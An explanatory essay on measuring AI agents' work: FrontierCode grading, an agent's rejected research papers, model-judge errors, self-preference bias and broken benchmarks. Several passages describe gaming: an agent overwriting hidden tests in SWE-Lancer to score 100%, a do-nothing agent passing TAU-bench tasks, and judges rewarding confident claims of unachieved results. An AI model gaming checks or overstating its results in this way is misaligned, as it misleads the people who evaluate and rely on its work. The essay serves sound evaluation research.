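The average score of the changes that passed can't exceed 100%, so the share of mergeable changes is at least as high as the overall score. When Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 in November, it reported a score of 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, the highest in its comparison. If the changes that passed averaged 85%, about 58% of changes were mergeable by the benchmark's criteria.

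Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) made the benchmark harder in October, with larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Eight models that had scored between 43.9% and 54.6% on version 1.1 scored between 17.7% and 45.5% on the new one. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first on both versions, but SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth.

To check the grading, each task's author tried to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution, then wrote a good solution that differed from the reference to see whether it would fail. The author also wrote four solutions of different quality to see whether their scores differed. A Cognition researcher reviewed every task, and researchers solved a random sample themselves. Lu and colleagues report a false positive rate 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's, but SWE-bench Pro is a weak benchmark to compare against because so many of its tasks turned out to be broken.

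These checks show that the criteria can tell prepared solutions apart. They are weaker evidence that the verdicts match what maintainers would decide about an agent's actual code. Testing that would require maintainers to review a sample of agents' changes without seeing the automatic verdicts, so that Cognition could count the disagreements. Outsiders can't easily run this test because the company keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination. Epoch AI's benchmark review *FrontierCode 1.1* gives that version the verdict "Not enough info".

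The benchmark may also be stricter than real maintainers. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project adopted, and Cognition says it often found subtle faults when reviewing the adopted code. Some changes that maintainers merged might therefore fail the benchmark. Scoring a few experienced human contributors under the same rules would show how far a score of 49.1% is from ordinary professional work.

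### Papers that reviewers would publish

Research has no maintainer to check an agent's work against a list, so *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used graders who had already worked on the same problem. Two human teams had each spent months on a paper and submitted it to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Before either paper was public, an agent received its central research question and tried to write a publishable paper. The human teams then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would. The agent could not have copied the teams' answers, because they were neither online nor in its training data.

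One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model that works with tables is receiving unexpected data. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8 with a general-purpose scaffold, had six days, $3,000 for model fees, and access to GPUs and the open web.

The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. On the second question, the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

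The agents handled the engineering well, so that wasn't the cause. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired their own computing setup, though people had to fix one scaffold fault. The literature reviews impressed both reviewers, and the agents' early hypotheses resembled those of the human teams. But the agents tested their best ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the results disappointed, and ended up with their weakest ones. On the persona question, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both runs ended with more than half the budget for model fees unspent.

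The reviewers were far from neutral, since they had answered the questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written the papers and were co-authors of the study. This would matter a great deal for a borderline paper, but the agents' own model reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit. The rejections still look justified, although an independent reviewer might have given slightly different marks. It is harder to say how far the agents were behind the human teams, because nobody graded the human papers on the same form.

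Two papers are also a small sample, and Opus 4.8 is no longer a leading model. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold, failed in nearly all the same ways. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that a limit measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date. Their groups of agents, which also used models from 2026, produced research notes and proofs in optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the parts they have checked. Correctness is a lower bar, since a correct result may not be interesting enough to publish.

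### Why high-scoring work gets rejected

Opus 4.8 matched the best expert's final score in TasteVal, yet it couldn't write an acceptable paper. Both tests involve AI research, but TasteVal returns a reliable score after each experiment, so the model can tell whether an idea is working. An agent working on an open question has to decide for itself what would count as an answer and whether the evidence is strong enough. TasteVal results also dropped when models had to guess how their work would be scored, which is consistent with this explanation, though the drop wasn't statistically significant.

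The arithmetic of acceptance is also harsher than that of an average. Suppose a piece of work has to meet *k* requirements, and the agent meets each one independently with probability *p*. Its average score is *p*, but the chance that the work meets all of them is

$$p^k.$$

If acceptable work must meet all ten of a task's requirements, and faults occur independently, an agent that meets 65% of requirements on average would produce acceptable work about 1% of the time. At 82% the figure is 14%, and at 95% it is 60%. Real faults tend to occur together, so flawless work is more common than this calculation predicts. Even so, an agent's average can rise for a long time before clients accept much of its work, and then acceptance can rise quickly.

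Many of the requirements are also unwritten. Cognition contrasts its tasks with a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task whose instructions list what the program must support, what it may leave out and how much faster it must run. A FrontierCode task might mention a bug in one part of the program when the same bug exists in another. An agent that fixes only the part mentioned has followed the instructions and would pass a test based on them, but a maintainer would expect it to look for the same bug elsewhere.

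A rejection sometimes reflects the judge's standards as much as the quality of the work. In one FrontierCode task, the agent had to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The user sees the same text, but the rubric treats the mixture as a blocker because a later change to the function could send the lines to different places. The concern is sensible, but another maintainer might have merged the code and tidied it up later. Conference reviewers also disagree. According to Kirgis and colleagues, two NeurIPS committees that judged the same papers reached different decisions on about a quarter of them.

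A single verdict also leaves out revision. A human contributor whose change falls short gets comments and tries again, whereas the agents in METR's study had one attempt, so METR doesn't treat the rejections as proof of a fundamental limit. Xu and colleagues distinguish work that ends when the agent delivers it from work that stays open while other people assess and approve it. Most professional work is the second kind, so a fairer test would give the agent the reviewer's comments and count how many rounds it needs. Feedback won't always be enough, though. The research agents received plenty of criticism from model reviewers, but they responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they needed a different approach.

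Work that fails the acceptance standard can still save time. If a consultant needs 40 hours to write a flood report and six to check and correct the agent's, the town saves 34 hours on a report it would have rejected as delivered. The saving disappears if the faults are hard to find. In a survey of 637 scientists that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking the output. To estimate the saving, evaluators would have to compare how long professionals take to bring the agent's work up to standard with how long they take to do the job from scratch.

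## How model judges err and how their errors change scores

The flood report's score of 0.75 is only as accurate as the pass and fail verdicts behind it. A judge is reliable if it gives the same verdict when it grades the same work again, and valid if that verdict is right. A judge that passed every report would be perfectly reliable, but its verdicts would not distinguish good reports from bad ones.

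In *The Stability Trap* (2026), Shergadwala measured how consistent four model judges were across repeated runs when they checked whether two human-resources applications had followed their instructions. The judges' verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time, but their reasons varied. For instructions that involved counting words, the most common reason appeared in as few as 19% of the runs. A judge might count 155 words in one run and 170 in the next, and still be right both times that the text is under a 200-word limit. With a text of 195 words, the same judge could easily be wrong, and this risk would not be apparent from its stable verdicts on shorter texts.

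### When 90% agreement means little

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. Evaluators compare two runs of the same judge to test its reliability, and compare the judge with an expert to test its validity.

The figure is misleading when nearly everything passes. Suppose an expert and a judge each pass 95 of 100 criteria but fail five different ones. They agree on 90 criteria, yet the judge has missed every fault that the expert found. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

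$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both graders kept their pass rates but assigned passes at random. In this example $p_e$ is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so kappa is −0.05, slightly worse than chance.

The same percentage can reflect real agreement. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), two groups of people checked 2,458 rubric criteria and agreed on 90.4%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.81 because only 54% of the criteria passed in the final labels.

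Kappa has critics because it can be very low even when two graders hardly ever disagree. Shergadwala prefers Gwet's AC1, which assumes that graders agree by chance only when they are uncertain. In the example with 100 criteria, AC1 is 0.89, which reasonably describes how often the graders match but doesn't show that the judge missed all the faults that the expert found. Evaluators can avoid this problem by reporting both the share of good work that the judge fails and the share of bad work that it passes.

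### From judge errors to agent scores

Let *s* be an agent's true success rate, *m* the share of its successes that the judge wrongly fails, and *f* the share of its failures that the judge wrongly passes. The expected score is

$$s(1-m) + (1-s)f = f + s(1-m-f).$$

With *m* = *f* = 0.1, the results are:

| True success rate | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 20% | 26% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 82% |

The judge's errors multiply every gap between agents by 1 − *m* − *f*, or 0.8, so the gap between the weakest and strongest agent shrinks from 70 points to 56. If the error rates are the same for every agent, the expected ranking stays the same, though chance can more easily reverse the order of two agents when the gap between them is smaller. The comparison with people can still be wrong if careful experts grade the human work and this judge grades the agent's. An agent that truly equals a 90% human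 score will then appear to be 8 points behind.

A judge's errors matter more when a submission must pass every criterion. If the judge wrongly fails 10% of satisfied criteria, independently, a flawless submission will pass all ten criteria only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

When a judge's error rates differ between agents, the ranking can change. Suppose agent A truly succeeds on 70% of tasks and agent B on 75%. The judge wrongly fails 10% of both agents' successes. But A writes long, polished reports, and the judge wrongly passes 25% of A's failures and only 10% of B's. A's expected score is then 63% + 7.5% = 70.5%, and B's is 67.5% + 2.5% = 70%, which puts A ahead of B.

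Model judges' errors can be very one-sided. *LazyMem* (2026), which compares memory systems for agents, reports a human check of 3,768 judge verdicts. The judge was wrong 294 times, and in 293 of those cases it had rejected a correct answer. In *SLMJury* (2026), by contrast, 60–65% of the best small judges' errors came from accepting wrong answers. Evaluators therefore can't know whether a judge is too strict or too lenient without measuring its errors.

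### RuVerBench

Peng and colleagues used their human labels to build RuVerBench, which tests if a judge can tell whether a piece of work meets one criterion. It has 1,615 criteria for research reports and 843 for coding agents' logs. The logs average 49,400 tokens, about seven times the length of the reports.

In the coding set, 698 of the 843 criteria are satisfied, so a judge that marked every criterion as satisfied would be right 83% of the time. Peng and colleagues therefore use balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on satisfied criteria and on unsatisfied ones, which would give that judge 50%.

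| Judge | Research reports | Coding logs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 89.3% | 70.8% |
| People (average of the two groups) | 94.5% | 90.5% |

Balanced accuracy *B* equals 1 − (*m* + *f*)/2, so the measured gap between two agents is 2*B* − 1 times the true gap. For coding work, a true gap of 10 points would appear as about 7.9 points with GPT-5.4 as the judge and 4.2 with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

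The best model judges did about as well as a group of trained people. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because Peng and colleagues derived the correct labels from the two groups' answers. They also left out about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, so judges may do worse on rubrics that still contain such criteria.

Judges often accepted partial evidence as full success. In an example based on a real case, an agent rightly refuses to reveal a secret key but tells the user about a confidential instruction. The criterion forbids mentioning the instruction, yet the judge passes the response because the agent protected the key. Judges also made the opposite mistake of demanding things the criterion did not require.

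As a judge, GPT-5.4 tended to be strict about coding and lenient about research, so error rates measured on one benchmark may not apply to another. Every judge that Peng and colleagues tested also became less accurate, often by more than 10 points, when asked for verdicts on four or five coding criteria at once.

### Regrading 207 runs

In *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments*, Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared two model judges' grades for the same work. The agents operated simulated laboratory instruments in 37 physics tasks. GPT-5.2 graded all 1,850 runs from 0 to 4, and GPT-5.4 regraded a sample of 207.

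The two judges gave 163 runs (79%) the same grade. GPT-5.4 gave 37 runs one point more, six runs one point less and one run two points more, so it was 0.16 points more lenient on average. The top two and bottom two agents had the same ranks under both judges. Some agents in the middle were only 0.01 points apart, so their order means little.

This is good evidence that the broad ranking does not depend on which of the two judges evaluators use, but weak evidence that the grades are right. Both judges relied on the same technical review of each run, written by GPT-5.2, so a mistake in the review could have skewed both judges' grades. Cai and colleagues leave a broad comparison with human graders to future work.

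### Judges that favour their own work

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested favouritism with criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas or a piece of code passes a test. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passes its own failures by the rate for unrelated models:

$$R = \frac{f_{\text{own}}}{f_{\text{unrelated}}}$$

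A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the programming tests, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5, while Qwen 3 235B showed no significant self-preference. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. A judge can be both accurate and biased if it rarely passes other models' failures. For example, a judge that wrongly passes 0.5% of other models' failures and 10% of its own has a ratio of 20.

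Self-preference changes the agent's score by (1 − *s*)(*f*<sub>own</sub> − *f*<sub>unrelated</sub>). With those invented rates, it would add about 5 points to the score of an agent that succeeds half the time, but only 1 point if the agent succeeds 90% of the time.

A model that misreads a problem when writing a program may misread it again when grading, which can look like self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares a judge's preference for its own wrong answer with its preference for an equally able model's wrong answer. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty. The remedy depends on the cause, because a judge from another company would not favour the agent as its own but might misread the same problem.

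On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 rated itself about 4 points higher than a panel of judges did. Hiding the author's name from the judge removed only about 8% of the bias in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), another medical study.

Judges can also favour models related to them. *CAREBench* (2026) found that judges were modestly more lenient towards their own model family in 7,489 decisions, after allowing for the judges' strictness and the quality of the responses. This could affect NatureBench's validity judge and TasteVal's auditor, which both checked work by related models.

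Style can influence judges too. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites early research that found a preference for longer answers, and Shergadwala cites evidence that judges often put length and tone ahead of meeting the requirements. An agent could therefore score higher by sounding confident about a result it has not achieved. To reduce this risk, Cai and colleagues told their judge to value sound methods and correct numbers over well-written explanations.

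### When the agent is more able than the judge

In *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) studied Omni-Judge, a judge less capable than the newer models it graded. Omni-Judge is a small model trained to compare answers with a reference for Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level mathematics problems. According to *Omni-MATH* (2024), it ranked models in the same order as GPT-4o did, which was reasonable evidence that it was reliable for the models of the time.

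Ballon and colleagues cleaned the problems and had five newer models solve 4,181 of them. Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini each graded the answers. Gemini 3 Pro moved into first place when GPT-5 mini was the judge. On the hardest problems, one model scored 12 points lower with Omni-Judge than with GPT-5 mini, while another scored 4 points higher.

The judges disagreed about 338 of GPT-5's answers, and two mathematicians examined 100 of these cases. Leaving out faulty problems and reference answers, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time. In one case the reference answer was a sum and GPT-5 had simplified it:

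$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(n+1-i,\ 2i-1) = \left\lceil\frac{n(n+1)}{3}\right\rceil$$

Omni-Judge rejected the answer because it looked different. GPT-5 mini recognised that the two expressions were equal.

The total score barely depended on the judge, so Omni-Judge must have wrongly accepted almost as many of GPT-5's answers as it wrongly rejected. Evaluators who compared only the totals would have missed hundreds of disagreements.

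A capable judge can still mark a correct answer wrong when the reference answer is incomplete. In one problem, the task was to find all pairs of positive integers that meet a condition. The reference listed four pairs but omitted (9, 2), which also works. GPT-5 gave a correct general description of the pairs, but the judge, GPT-5 mini, marked it wrong because it had instructions to treat the reference as correct.

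### When checking is easier than solving

The usual reply is that a judge doesn't need to be as capable as the agent, because checking an answer is easier than finding it. Ballon and colleagues' results partly support this. When given a reference answer, GPT-5 mini could usually tell whether GPT-5, a larger model, was right.

Checking is easiest when the judge can compare an answer with a sound reference, run the program, or test a proposed solution against explicit conditions. Noticing what is missing is harder. A judge can fail a proof after finding one bad step, but has to verify every step to pass it correctly. In the flood report, a judge can easily confirm that there is a damage estimate. Noticing that the estimate ignores a tributary takes much of the knowledge needed to write the report.

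*RealMath-Eval* (2026) found that models that were strong at solving problems were not necessarily good at grading students' mathematics. They were often too lenient about gaps in logic and sometimes gave credit for reasoning that wasn't there. Greater ability does help in other cases, since checking an answer can be too hard for a particular judge even though it may be easier than solving the problem. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a person who couldn't see the benchmark's labels reviewed 69 difficult cases in which only one of two judges, GPT-6 Astra and the weaker JEV, had matched the label. The person sided with GPT-6 Astra 57 times and with JEV once.

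### Faults in the benchmark itself

A benchmark with broken tasks gives unreliable scores even if its judge is perfect. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which separates two requirements. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that a passing grade indicates the agent succeeded.

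They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. The faults misstated performance by up to 100% in relative terms:

- In TAU-bench's airline tasks, an agent that did nothing scored 38%, higher than an agent built on GPT-4o. Some requests were deliberately impossible, and the grader checked only that the agent had left the database unchanged.
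- In SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without doing any of them. The tests were in a password-protected archive, but the agent could overwrite them without the password.
- In the Chrome section of OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, changes to websites had broken 13 of 46 tasks. This lowered one agent's score by 28 points.

The benchmarks' designers may have fixed these faults since 2025. Most of them were in ordinary code, so replacing a model judge with a program doesn't guarantee correct grades.

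Models can help find such faults. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, which gives a language model a task's instructions, reference solution, grading code and software setup, and asks it to look for contradictions. In ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks that experts had already reviewed, BenchGuard helped find 12 faults that the benchmark's developers confirmed. In one task, the instructions asked for chemical codes, but the grader checked for drug names.

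In an audit of 50 bioinformatics tasks, five models together found 20 of the 24 problems that experts had identified independently (83.3%), while the best single model found 13 (54.2%). The audit cost less than $15. It produced 383 findings, many of them duplicates or minor, so people still have to decide which ones are real. The models sometimes noticed problems the experts had missed, such as a reference solution that silently dropped two samples, which all five flagged.

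### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it can reduce | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating one judge | Random changes of verdict | The judge's consistent mistakes |
| Using several different judges | Favouritism and individual blind spots | Mistakes the judges share |
| Human spot checks | Uncertainty about the judge's error rates | Human mistakes and rare faults outside the sample |
| Program checks | Errors on anything code can measure | Faults in the code and qualities it can't measure |
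| Published logs | Mistakes that outsiders can find by regrading | Anything the logs leave out |

Running the same judge several times improves reliability more than validity. On RuVerBench, most of the gain came within the first three to five votes. Different judges can correct one another's errors. If three judges each erred independently on 10% of criteria, their majority verdict would be wrong on only 2.8%. In practice, though, judges tend to err on the same cases. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared three judges with users' votes on 2,351 pairs of answers. All three disagreed with the user's vote on 15.8% of pairs, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. Some users may have chosen the worse answer, so 15.8% is not the judges' shared error rate. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of judges reduced self-preference but did not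 eliminate it.

Human spot checks can reveal a judge's error rates if they cover both passes and fails, but people also make mistakes. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found 121 disagreements between a panel of model judges and a human grader across 1,000 proofs. A stronger model regraded 40 of these without access to either verdict and agreed with the judges on 18. This is a good reason to have a second expert review disputed cases, although it doesn't prove the human grader wrong.

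Evaluators can also use a small human-graded sample to correct the scores on a larger set. Suppose a judge grades 1,000 submissions, people and the judge both grade another 100, and *m* = *f* = 0.1. Evaluators take the average of the human grade minus the judge's grade on the 100 and add it to the judge's average score on the 1,000. For an agent with a true success rate of 60%, the standard error is about 3.5 points, compared with 4.9 from the 100 human grades alone. For an agent at 90%, it is 3.3 points, compared with 3.0, so the human grades alone give a more precise estimate. Better weighting would help, but *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the agent, no such method can cut the required number of human grades by more than half.

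Shergadwala recommends leaving everything that code can verify to code, as *PAPERBENCHX* does, and using model judges only for questions of meaning.

Published logs let outsiders regrade old runs with a better judge or a corrected rubric, without paying to run the agents again. The logs are most useful when they include the submission, the rubric and the judge's reason for each verdict. Publishing all this can expose a private benchmark's tasks and answers.
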